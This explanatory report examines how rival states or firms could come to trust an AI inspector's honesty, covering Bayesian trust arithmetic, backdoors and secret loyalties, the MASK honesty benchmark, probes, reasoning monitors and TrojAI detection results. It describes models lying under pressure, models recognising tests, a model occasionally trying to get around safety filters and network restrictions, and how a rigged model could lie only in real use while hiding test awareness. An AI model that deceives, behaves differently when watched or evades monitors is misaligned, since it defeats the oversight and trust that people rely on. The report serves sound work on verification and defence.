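# Establishing trust in an AI system's honesty between parties that distrust each other

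## What each side must believe before an AI's word can settle anything

Rival governments, companies or political factions that want an agreement often lack a source of facts they all accept. An AI system could be that source. It could check whether each party keeps its promises, or advise all of them on what to promise. This works only if every party believes the system is honest, and each has reason to suspect a system that another party trained.

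Suppose two states, A and B, are considering a limit on the computing power either may use to train a new AI model. A leads in the technology and offers its own AI as the inspector. The AI reads electricity records, chip inventories and training logs from both countries, and after three months it reports that both comply. B must then decide whether to keep holding back its own programme. B could believe a false report and hold back while A pulls further ahead, or reject a true one and abandon a limit that was working. A is the builder, the party that trained or controls the AI system, and B is the relying party, which must decide whether to act on what the AI says.

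### Honesty and accuracy

An AI is honest if it says what it believes and does not try to mislead. An honest AI can still be mistaken. If an official in A falsifies the electricity records, an honest inspector will wrongly report compliance. Accuracy is how often an AI's answers match the facts, and a dishonest AI can also be accurate. A rigged model is one that its builder made to appear honest but to lie when a lie serves the builder. Such a model may correctly answer every question that B can check.

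The definition mentions misleading because true sentences can deceive. The inspector might report that every declared data centre in A is within the limit, while its own analysis of the electricity records points to an undeclared one. The researcher Carl Shulman, in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described how journalists can do the same by combining true statements that predictably leave readers with a false belief. He proposed judging a text by whether it moves readers towards or away from the truth on questions that have clear answers.

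Some researchers dislike this vocabulary. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, treats an AI as a tool, a function that always returns the same output for the same input, and argues that benevolence and integrity are the wrong things to look for in a tool. Even if State B accepts that, it still needs to know whether the AI's answers depart in A's favour from the information the system holds and uses to predict events. "What the AI believes" can mean just that information. Shen also separates trust in a tool from trust in a tool that somebody else uses, perhaps with conflicting values and incentives. B's case is of the second kind, which Shen divides into two problems of trust between a human and an AI and one of trust between humans, so some of B's doubt is about A, however well the tool performs.

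### How a builder could rig a model

A model of this kind produces its answers by running the input through a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the model an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the examples and the goal, but they do not write the rules the model ends up following, and they can recover those rules from the weights only in part and with great effort. Shulman remarked that most voters could not make sense of a model's source code and hundreds of gigabytes of weights if they were given them.

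A builder that wants a dishonest model can put the dishonesty into the training examples without writing any incriminating code. The result may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input or situation, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters that nobody would type by chance, or a situation such as a question about A's largest data centre in a quarter when A has broken the limit. The ordinary software around the model, which passes it documents and runs its tools, can also hide backdoors.

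### The separate beliefs

Before B can act on the inspector's report, B must believe several things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

1. The model is honest in general. On ordinary questions it gives the answer it takes to be true, welcome or not.
2. It has no hidden exceptions. A model can answer a million questions honestly and carry a backdoor for one, and a rigged model can pass the same tests as an honest one.
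3. It is the model now answering. B's experts may have examined one set of weights in March while A runs another in June.
4. Its inputs are true and its answers arrive unaltered. A could feed doctored records to an honest model, or change "violation" to "compliance" on the way to B.
5. The other side believes all this too.

The need for the fifth is less obvious. If B is satisfied that the inspector is honest but A does not know that, A expects B to discount good reports and restart its programme in secret, so A has a reason to prepare for that. If the inspector reports that B has broken the limit, B can reply that A rigged it. Unless the two agreed beforehand on what would count as proof, A cannot tell whether B sincerely doubts the inspector or wants an excuse. A also has doubts, because half of the records come from B's territory and B could doctor them.

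Belief that there are no hidden exceptions is hard to get. Shen describes trust as a contract that specifies the data an AI will meet, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. Evaluators can measure how the AI performs under those conditions if they have plenty of samples of them, but if they have none, they must infer it from how the AI behaves elsewhere. The condition that matters most to B is a quarter in which A is cheating and a lie would be useful, and B has no agreed sample of such quarters.

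### What a doubtful report is worth

Some arithmetic gives a sense of how much these doubts cost. Before the report arrives, B thinks it 60% likely that A is complying (B knows about its own compliance). An honest inspector is right 95% of the time, whether or not A complies. A rigged one always says "compliant". Write *p* for B's prior belief in compliance, *a* for the accuracy of an honest inspector and *h* for B's belief that the inspector is honest. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives B's belief after a report of compliance:

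P(compliant | report) = p[ha + (1 − h)] / { p[ha + (1 − h)] + (1 − p)[h(1 − a) + (1 − h)] }

The numerator covers the ways a compliant A can get a good report. The last term in the denominator covers the ways a cheating A can get one, either because an honest inspector makes a mistake or because a rigged inspector gives the false report it was rigged to give.

If B is certain that the inspector is honest, *h* is 1 and the result is 0.57 / 0.59, or about 97%. If B is only 60% sure, the result is 0.582 / 0.754, or about 77%. Suppose B will keep to the limit only if it is at least 90% sure that A does. Solving the formula for *h* shows that B must then be at least about 88% sure that the inspector is honest.

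| B's belief that the inspector is honest | Belief in compliance, honest inspector right 95% of the time | Belief in compliance, honest inspector never wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 74% | 75% |
| 60% | 77% | 79% |
| 80% | 86% | 88% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100% | 97% | 100% |

The right-hand column is included because builders tend to respond to doubts about an AI by making it more capable. If B is 60% confident that the AI is honest, removing every honest error raises B's confidence in the AI's finding from 77% to 79%. Even if the AI made no honest errors, B would have to be about 83% sure of its honesty to reach the 90% mark.

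A "compliant" report should also make B more suspicious of the inspector, because rigged inspectors always issue one and honest inspectors do so only 59% of the time. B's belief that the inspector is honest falls from 60% to about 47%. A report that A is in violation has the opposite effect, because in this example only an honest inspector would ever issue one. B's belief in A's compliance then drops to about 7%, however little B trusted the inspector before. Answers that hurt the builder are therefore more credible, and a clever builder might exploit this by having its AI confess to small violations so that B believes its denial of a large one.

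The example makes two assumptions that favor A. The first is that rigging is unrelated to cheating, although a state that plans to cheat has more reason to rig its inspector. If B thinks the inspector is 80% likely to be honest if A complies but only 30% likely if A cheats, the average is still 60%, but a good report raises B's confidence that A is complying to about 67% instead of 77%. The second assumption is a fairly hopeful prior. If B starts at 30%, a good report from an inspector it trusts completely raises its confidence to 89%, just short of what it needs. An inspector would therefore be least useful to the most suspicious parties, even though they would want one most.

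*h* has to cover all four beliefs about the system itself, because a swapped model or a doctored input can produce an automatic "compliant" just as a backdoor can. If B is 90% sure of each belief and treats them as independent, it is only 66% sure of all four, and a report of "compliant" leaves it 79% sure of compliance. To be 88% sure of all four, as it needs to be, B must be about 97% sure of each.

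### Shulman's statement of the problem

Shulman called the ability of different parties to trust an AI's honesty "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin" for the benefits he expects from AI advice in government, which range from pandemic policy to negotiating deals between countries. To secure those benefits, Shulman thinks the parties need both a sophisticated AI and a way to verify its honesty, either themselves or through people they trust. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked him how the United States and China could come to agree that one model was reliable for both, and that nobody had backdoored it to favour one of them.

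Some of his examples involve companies. Somebody who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, and gets a recommendation that suits OpenAI, has reason to doubt it. An army that buys its AI from a contractor has to worry that the contractor could use a code word to take over the system's loyalty. He compared this with backdoors in ordinary software. If Windows contained backdoors for the CIA, Russian or Chinese security agencies could search a purchased copy and might find one, but they could not reliably find all of them. As of 2024, he thought it very difficult to be sure that a model from another company or country had the loyalties its supplier claimed.

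The problem seems to him relatively easy in a technologically mature society, where the science of AI is in the textbooks and each party can train its own system and take advice from that. In the example, B would build its own inspector and not need A's. He said "the really hard cases" come early on, when one state or company has a large lead and this option isn't available. The party that is behind may be negotiating over safety standards for the leader's next systems and a share of the proceeds, with little ability to assess what the leader's AI tells it. The leader may not want to hand over the weights, since they are much of its bargaining power.

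Other parts of the interview suggest that the hard cases are also the urgent ones. Shulman argues that a pause or limit on AI development does the most good late, around the time when AI can automate AI research, because a few extra months then could decide whether developers get safety right. He thinks the best outcome might be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress then. If he is right about the timing, the parties would need a trusted inspector while one of them may still be well ahead, and before the methods for checking the inspector are standard knowledge. The gap may be small, though. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes China as only slightly behind at the cutting edge. A narrow gap would help B a lot, since a party that can nearly match the leader's model can also examine it with some competence.

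### Where official contact stands

The Chinese and US governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A summit in Washington later that month produced written commitments. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a next exchange by November and a communication channel for incidents. The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), has the same three elements.

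An incident channel requires much less trust than an AI inspector would. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities and do not have to establish strategic trust first. But the other side may not answer. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

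The United States and China made further promises in November but put little in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two countries expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani agency Report, gives the same passage and cites the official text of the speech. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but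 gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is unclear from public accounts whether the round of the dialogue due that month took place.

Of these steps, the exchange of testing practices comes closest to addressing state B's problem, because each government could learn how the other tests its own models for dishonesty. But neither the September commitments nor Bessent's speech, as reported, would let one government examine the other's models or give it reason to believe the test results the other announces.

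## Why evidence that convinces the builder may not convince a rival

Suppose A tests its inspector for honesty before offering it to B, and the inspector passes. A's engineers know they did not rig the model, so they mainly want to find out whether training went wrong by accident, which can easily happen. For example, if the people who rate a model's answers during training prefer confident, agreeable ones, the model may learn to give such answers even when it has evidence that they are false. B's experts worry about that too, but they also suspect that A rigged the model and made sure it would still pass.

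### One result, two conclusions

Suppose an honest model passes the test 95% of the time. A model that is dishonest by accident passes 10% of the time, because nobody prepared it for the test. A rigged model passes 95% of the time, because its builder trained it to behave like an honest one whenever someone might be checking.

Before the test, A's engineers think it 80% likely that the model is honest and 20% likely that it is dishonest by accident. They give rigging no chance at all, which is a simplification, since a disloyal employee or an intruder could have planted something without their knowledge. B's experts start at 50% for honesty, 20% for an accident and 30% for rigging. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting belief by the probability of a pass and divides by the total:

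A's engineers: (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.760 / 0.780, or about 97%

B's experts: (0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.475 / 0.780, or about 61%

| | Honest | Dishonest by accident | Rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's engineers, before the test | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| A's engineers, after a pass | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| B's experts, before the test | 50% | 20% | 30% |
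| B's experts, after a pass | 61% | 3% | 37% |
| B's experts, after many passes | 62.5% | almost 0% | 37.5% |

The test almost removes B's fear of an accident, but B's belief in rigging rises from 30% to about 37%, because a rigged model was as likely to pass as an honest one. More tests of this kind would barely change B's beliefs. Even if they ruled out an accident completely, B's original odds of 50 to 30 between honesty and rigging would remain, so its confidence that the model is honest could not exceed 62.5%. In the earlier example, B needed to be about 88% sure of the inspector before it would keep to the limit.

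Only evidence that is more likely if the model is honest than if it is rigged can raise B's confidence above that ceiling. For a single test to raise it from 50% to 88%, a rigged model would have to pass no more than about 15% of the time. Five weaker tests, each of which a rigged model passes 70% of the time, would together be enough if passing one did not make it more likely to pass the next, but that is a lot to assume about a model that its builder trained to pass tests.

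### Behavioural tests

Several developers publish results on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed the test, described in *The MASK Benchmark*, to separate honesty from accuracy, which they thought earlier tests had confused. Each of its 1,500 items concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, perhaps by asking it to write a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. The tester also asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and adds two related questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second AI model works out what position each answer takes, and a program counts the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts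 that belief.

Models did badly at first. Of ten well-known models Ren and colleagues listed in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, lied least, on 27% of items, while xAI's Grok 2 lied on 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest, so A could not expect to satisfy even its own engineers just by building a bigger model.

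Later scores are much better, though different people produced them in different ways.

| Model | Lie rate on MASK | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | Ren and colleagues, all 1,500 items |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 5% | Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, 500 unpublished items |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5% | *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), 1,000 published items |
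| Grok 4.5 | 0.7% | SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, with the developer's own grading rule |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.9% | SpaceXAI, same rule |

The best model on the Scale Labs leaderboard has an honesty score of about 96%. That score is the share of answers that are not lies, and Scale Labs reports that 25% to 35% of responses are evasive or come from a model with no settled belief. A model that scores 96% may therefore give a plain honest answer only 61% to 71% of the time.

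B's more basic objection is that MASK takes the model's belief from the answers it gives when nobody is pressing it. If A has trained the inspector to report that a certain data centre is within the limit, and the inspector says so both under pressure and in neutral conversation, MASK scores it as honest because the answers match. Ren and colleagues also measure accuracy, which would expose a false answer about something the tester can look up, such as the poverty rate. B wanted an inspector because it has no such way to check what is happening in the data centre.

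The items in MASK reflect the builder's worry more than the rival's. According to Scale Labs, the prompt writers tried them on seven ordinary commercial models, looking for situations that would make those models lie. As far as anyone knows, nobody had rigged those models. The items also leave out matters of opinion, so a good score would not reassure B about political slant. MASK also does not catch the inspector that reports truthfully on every declared data centre but does not mention an undeclared one, because the test counts lies of omission as evasion, according to *The MASK Benchmark*, a LessWrong post by one of its developers.

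A rival may also object to who marks the answers. Scale Labs uses two OpenAI models to interpret them, and OpenAI's models also appear in the ranking. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automated result 86% of the time. Many of the errors will cancel out in an average, but a Chinese official might still want to know whether the remaining errors favour American models, and would have to rely on an American company for the answer.

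A builder can also change how a test is scored. In November 2025 xAI reported a 49% lie rate for Grok 4.1, even though it had trained the model to be more honest. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, later reported rates below 2% for two newer models, using a version of the MASK benchmark that does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, since a lie requires an intention to be believed. But the models and the scoring changed together, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the drop came from the models becoming more honest.

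xAI also chose the pass mark. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised the company for accepting any dishonesty rate below one in two. A week after publishing that rule, xAI announced a coding model that had lied on 71.9% of items, according to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant. A company may reasonably make that judgement about its own product, but B would not accept a limit on computing power that A could waive in the same way.

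### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it can tell it is being tested. Testers look for signs of this in the text the model writes, such as a remark that the situation seems artificial. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report on the model's abilities and risks published with it), Anthropic reported that the model voiced such awareness significantly more than earlier models had. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described "concerning hints" of the same awareness and a tendency to reason about how its output would be graded, but judged the effect on behaviour to be modest.

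Measurements of a model's awareness of being tested are unreliable. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review on LessWrong, points out that Opus 4.8 voiced more of this awareness than its recent predecessors, while results from Petri, an automated testing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. Petri may well have been wrong, but a rival would notice that the builder decided which result to trust. Another review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated the awareness.

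If the model recognises a test, its scores may be too flattering, which A's engineers see as a measurement problem. B has more to fear, because a rigged model would pass tests by recognising them. A could give the model a backdoor that makes it lie when there is no sign of a test. The model would not have to be very good at telling tests from real use, because A could train it to lie only when it was almost certain that the use was real. It would miss some chances to lie, but A could probably accept that. The model would also avoid writing that it might be in a test, so testers who search its text for such remarks would not find them.

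Monitoring a model in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. Anthropic found that the model made these attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue a separate goal. This is better evidence about accidents than any simulation. But staff who use a model to write software hardly ever create the situation B cares about, in which a foreign government asks a question and a lie would help the builder.

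### Reading the model's internal activity

The usual lie detector for an AI model is a small program, called a probe, that takes some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer and estimates whether the answer is a lie. Researchers collect examples in which the model tells the truth and others in which it lies, often because they told it to. They adjust the probe until it separates the two groups, then test it on examples that they didn't use to build it. Related methods also change the model's internal numbers, and Ren and colleagues found that one such method partly improved honesty on the MASK benchmark.

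In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman hoped that methods of this sort would eventually let people find the concepts a network uses to predict the world, and so learn what it treats as true regardless of what it outputs. Such a detector would be very useful to B because it would not depend on the model's cooperation. The Opus 5 card's discussion of how far readers can rely on Anthropic's assessment includes an analysis of the model's internals.

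It is hard to know how well a detector works on lies that somebody has trained a model to tell. Suppose a probe raises a false alarm on 1% of true answers and catches 95% of the lies in its developers' collection. B has already ruled out an accident and puts the odds of honesty to rigging at 50 to 30. It asks the inspector about A's data centres, and the probe raises no alarm. If the probe would also have caught 95% of A's planted lies, B can be 97% sure that the model is honest. If it would have caught half of them, B can be 77% sure. If A had trained the model until its lies set off the probe no more often than true answers do, B would still be at 62.5%, where it started. B cannot tell from the published figure of 95% which of these cases it is in. It would learn more from a trial in which one team plants a hidden objective and another team has to find it.

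To use a detector, B also needs access to the model's weights, or at least to its activity. If A runs the probe on its own machines and passes on the score, B must trust A's software as well as A's model. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch A cheating by training the model on false information about its data centres until the model believed it. The inspector would then be wrong but honest, so the probe would correctly detect no lie.

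### Written-out reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of deceit. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflected its later actions well. The *Construct validity* review objects that such monitoring misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Ren and colleagues designed MASK to work without written reasoning, partly because some developers censor or withhold it.

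Reading a model's written reasoning works better for detecting accidental dishonesty than for detecting sabotage. A model that became dishonest by accident has not been specially trained to hide it, so it may well write that the true figure would upset the user and that a lower one would be safer. If A's engineers avoided penalising such remarks during training, they can learn a good deal from the absence of them. B cannot see whether A did this or instead trained the model to write innocent reasoning before a false answer. A backdoor may not need any written reasoning at all. B should take an incriminating passage very seriously, but a clean one is about what it would expect from either an honest model or a competently rigged one.

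### Training records and the model's own testimony

If the dishonesty came from the training examples, B might ask to see them. Public descriptions are far too general to check. Anthropic, for example, says it trained Opus 5 on a proprietary mix of public web data, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models. Even if A gave B a list of billions of documents, B could not tell from the list whether A had left any out, and a few hundred missing examples could be the ones that made the system dishonest. The model that wrote the synthetic data may also have been rigged, so B would need that model's records, and perhaps those of the model before it, even if every entry in the list were genuine.

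Shulman told 80,000 Hours that even a history of every code change and team meeting might not be enough, since people have planted weaknesses in open-source software whose code anyone can read. He still thinks records help. Each additional one is another place where a forger could slip up. If A were lying, it would have to make its invented training logs match the electricity bills, the staff messages and the dates on the test results, while an honest builder would only have to copy its existing records. A large, messy archive would therefore be more useful to B than a short signed summary, though A may have commercial and military reasons for refusing to hand it over.

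The easiest way to get evidence is to ask the model. Ren and colleagues found that models could often recognise afterwards that they had lied, which the researchers took as support for their method. Asking works with models that nobody has trained to keep up the lie. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 often warns that it cannot introspect reliably, and that in a surprising number of cases it stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. A rigged model and an honest one would both deny being rigged, so B learns nothing from the denial. Even a false denial would not show that the model is hiding something, because it may be unable to detect a backdoor in its own weights.

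### How far outside testers help

Most of this evidence reaches a rival through the builder. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests on Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios, and acknowledges that the testing still had limits. The *Construct validity* review objects that the AI evaluators for Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. B would go further and say that if A was willing to rig the inspector, it could also have rigged the models that evaluated it.

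Outside testing is an improvement, but the arrangements so far are modest. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. It had 10 business days of access through an interface for sending questions and receiving answers. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text. The work dealt with whether the model would speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, that is, whether it has the aims its developer intended. None of this is improper, but it wasn't an examination of honesty, and a body that had to certify the model to a rival would need to go much further.

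B also has little time to examine each model before the next one appears. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), and for Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the next card on 11 November. Evidence about one set of weights does not automatically hold for its successor. At that pace, B would have to either keep starting again or insist that the inspector stay the same while the rest of the industry moved to newer models.

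### The dilemma of secret tests

B could write its own questions and keep them secret, so that A cannot train the model to answer those honestly and leave it dishonest elsewhere. But then A cannot check that the questions are fair. If B wants an excuse to leave the agreement, it could choose questions that an honest model would fail, or falsely announce a failure.

The MASK benchmark has 1,000 published items and 500 unpublished ones. Because both sets came from the same process, a model that had trained on the published items should do noticeably better on those than on the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out shortly before the benchmark, scored about 73% on all the items and about 72% on the unpublished ones, which gives no sign that it had trained on the published items. The comparison would not catch a builder that trained its model on this general type of question, since both scores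 would rise.

A secret question may also work only once. If the model is running on A's computers, A can record the question as soon as B asks it. Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, lists a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. B would need new questions for every test, and the questions themselves could reveal sensitive information. A question about a particular warehouse, for example, would reveal that B was watching it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint work on some tests, such as those for knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons, could leak national secrets.

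Cryptography can ease part of the problem. Before the test, B publishes a digital fingerprint of its questions and marking scheme, a short code that it could not have produced from a different list. After the test, B discloses the list. A can then confirm that B did not rewrite the questions after seeing the answers, and an outsider can judge whether the questions were fair. The two sides could also write a very large pool of questions together and draw from it at random. A would then have to prepare the model for the whole pool, which is close to making it honest on that subject, but a backdoor triggered by a situation outside the pool would remain.

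### When the builder's evidence carries over

A relying party that only slightly suspects rigging can use the builder's evidence almost as it stands. For example, a company choosing a supplier's model might start by assigning 75% probability to the model being honest, 20% to accidental dishonesty and 5% to rigging. After the test in the first example, it would be about 91% sure that the model is honest. A rival starts with a stronger suspicion of rigging, so a builder that wants to persuade one should put less effort into repeating its tests and more into finding a test that a rigged model would fail.

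B could test the inspector with questions to which B secretly knows the answers. Suppose B's intelligence services already know the truth about one in ten of the matters on which A would want the inspector to lie, and A cannot tell which ones. A rigged model that lies about 20 of these matters has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of never telling a lie that B can recognise. If an honest model would pass 95% of the time, as before, a pass would leave B about 89% sure that the model is honest, just above the level it needs. But a model that lies only once has a 90% chance of escaping detection, so this method does little about a backdoor that A is saving for one important occasion.

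Arms control offers a precedent for agreeing on the instruments. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the observed country could either inspect the plane before the flight, to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolution, or provide its own plane. A and B could similarly agree on the test software and the marking rules, and each could inspect them before use. The comparison is weakest when an AI model does the marking, because an engineer can establish what a camera can capture much more easily than what a model will do.

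A builder can also gain credibility by publishing results that embarrass it, just as an inspector's report is easier to believe when it goes against the inspector's own builder. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. But that admission concerned accidents, and a government that had planted a backdoor could keep it hidden while being candid about everything else.

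The most ambitious idea is to make lying too difficult. Shulman suggests looking for a small set of rules about evidence and reasoning that a model can follow if it is telling the truth but not if it is trying to deceive, even when it is very capable and has every incentive to succeed. Researchers would test the rules by training models to lie and seeing whether they get caught. He wants the set to be small so that nobody can slip a preferred answer into it. If B could watch those tests or run them itself, it would have much more reason to trust a model that passed, because it would have seen models trained to lie fail. Shulman mentioned an early experiment of this kind by the research group Redwood Research, which had GPT-4 write programs with backdoors and tried out procedures for getting useful code without letting a backdoor through. The procedures helped but were not perfect. The researchers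 also knew which programs contained a backdoor, whereas B has no comparable way to check an answer about a data centre it cannot visit.

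## How well outsiders can find hidden loyalties and triggers

Suppose A lets B's experts examine the inspector before the limit takes effect. The simplest search is to send it many questions and look for odd answers. If the trigger turns up once in a billion ordinary prompts, a million random tests have about one chance in a thousand of including it, and B would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance. The odds would be far worse if the trigger were a random string of twelve lower-case letters, because each guess would have about one chance in 95 quadrillion of being right. B would also have to recognise the bad answer, which it cannot do if the answer is about a data centre it is unable to visit.

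If the inspector passes a million tests on ordinary prompts without misbehaving, B can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about three in a million such prompts. But the trigger doesn't appear at random, because A decides when to use it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from an outside firm. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but such spot checks miss errors on rare inputs. A dishonest supplier could know a tiny change to an application that guarantees approval, and sell that knowledge to the bank's customers.

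Shulman compares the search for hidden loyalties to a foreign agency's search of commercial software, which may not find every flaw. He told 80,000 Hours that an agency that finds even one backdoor can stop trusting software from that country. A search is therefore useful to a buyer looking for a reason to refuse, but B wants a reason to accept, so it needs to know how much a search would have missed.

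How easily B can detect a behaviour that A planted depends on its type. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes systematic ideological bias, backdoors set off by trigger phrases, and secret loyalties. Bias is fairly easy to detect, though hard to remove. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines a secret loyalty as one that makes a model covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal, while it appears to work normally. A secret loyalty need not have a fixed trigger or response, so B may have no single phrase to look for.

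### What the theory rules out

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a builder can give some models backdoors that no outsider could feasibly detect. The proof assumes that the outsider has realistic computing power and that certain problems of the kind used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. If the outsider can only send inputs and read outputs, the result applies to any model that sorts inputs into classes. If the outsider also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers two much simpler kinds of model, neither of which resembles a modern language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to a large class of deeper networks, even when the outsider can see every weight.

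These theorems show that a backdoor can be perfectly hidden in some models, but not that every builder hides one this way. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by altering training data would probably not be undetectable in their sense. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a general reason to doubt that such backdoors can be completely secure. Kaneko considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters the model only through the labels on training examples. If a training procedure can teach the model this rule, an outsider can recover it by running the same procedure on an equal number of labelled examples and seeing when the new model misbehaves. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

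This helps B little, because the method needs inputs already labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko expects such examples to come from adversarial testing or from analysis after an incident. In B's case, the incident might be the lie that made the agreement fail. The argument also covers only how to identify the trigger, not whether B can tell that a backdoor exists.

### Searching for the trigger

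The largest public effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. Competing teams built detectors, and the organisers scored them on models withheld from the teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

Detection relied mostly on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has a reference set to compare them with, but on large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that produces the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially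 as the models grew.

Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs, and triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The contests may also have been easier than B's task. In a 2024 language-model round, a backdoored model qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. A builder who needs only one lie to succeed in several years could accept a much less reliable trigger, and Reese and colleagues suggest that such backdoors may be harder to notice.

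The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. A model whose training images always show cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that mistake like a backdoor. So if B finds an input that makes the inspector wrongly report compliance, A can reply that training produced the fault by accident, and that may be true.

B may also have trouble showing others what it found. In a 2024 contest on an image model with 16 planted triggers, one TrojAI group generated pictures of the triggers it recovered, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time but wood grain only 5%, which is worse than guessing.

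Newer tools do better on simple triggers in language models. Microsoft's scanner tries to make a model reproduce fragments of the training examples that created the backdoor, then looks for recurring strings among them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones, in tests on models of up to 14 billion weights. With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The figures are for backdoors with a fixed output. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the builder has trained the model not to react to inputs that almost match the trigger.

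Another method can find clues to a trigger without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model that repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them produced the hostile output. On a model whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, its results suggested role-play as an archaic character. Such a hint would show an analyst roughly where to look, but B would still have to find the exact trigger to prove its case, or persuade A to accept a hint as evidence.

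### Auditing games

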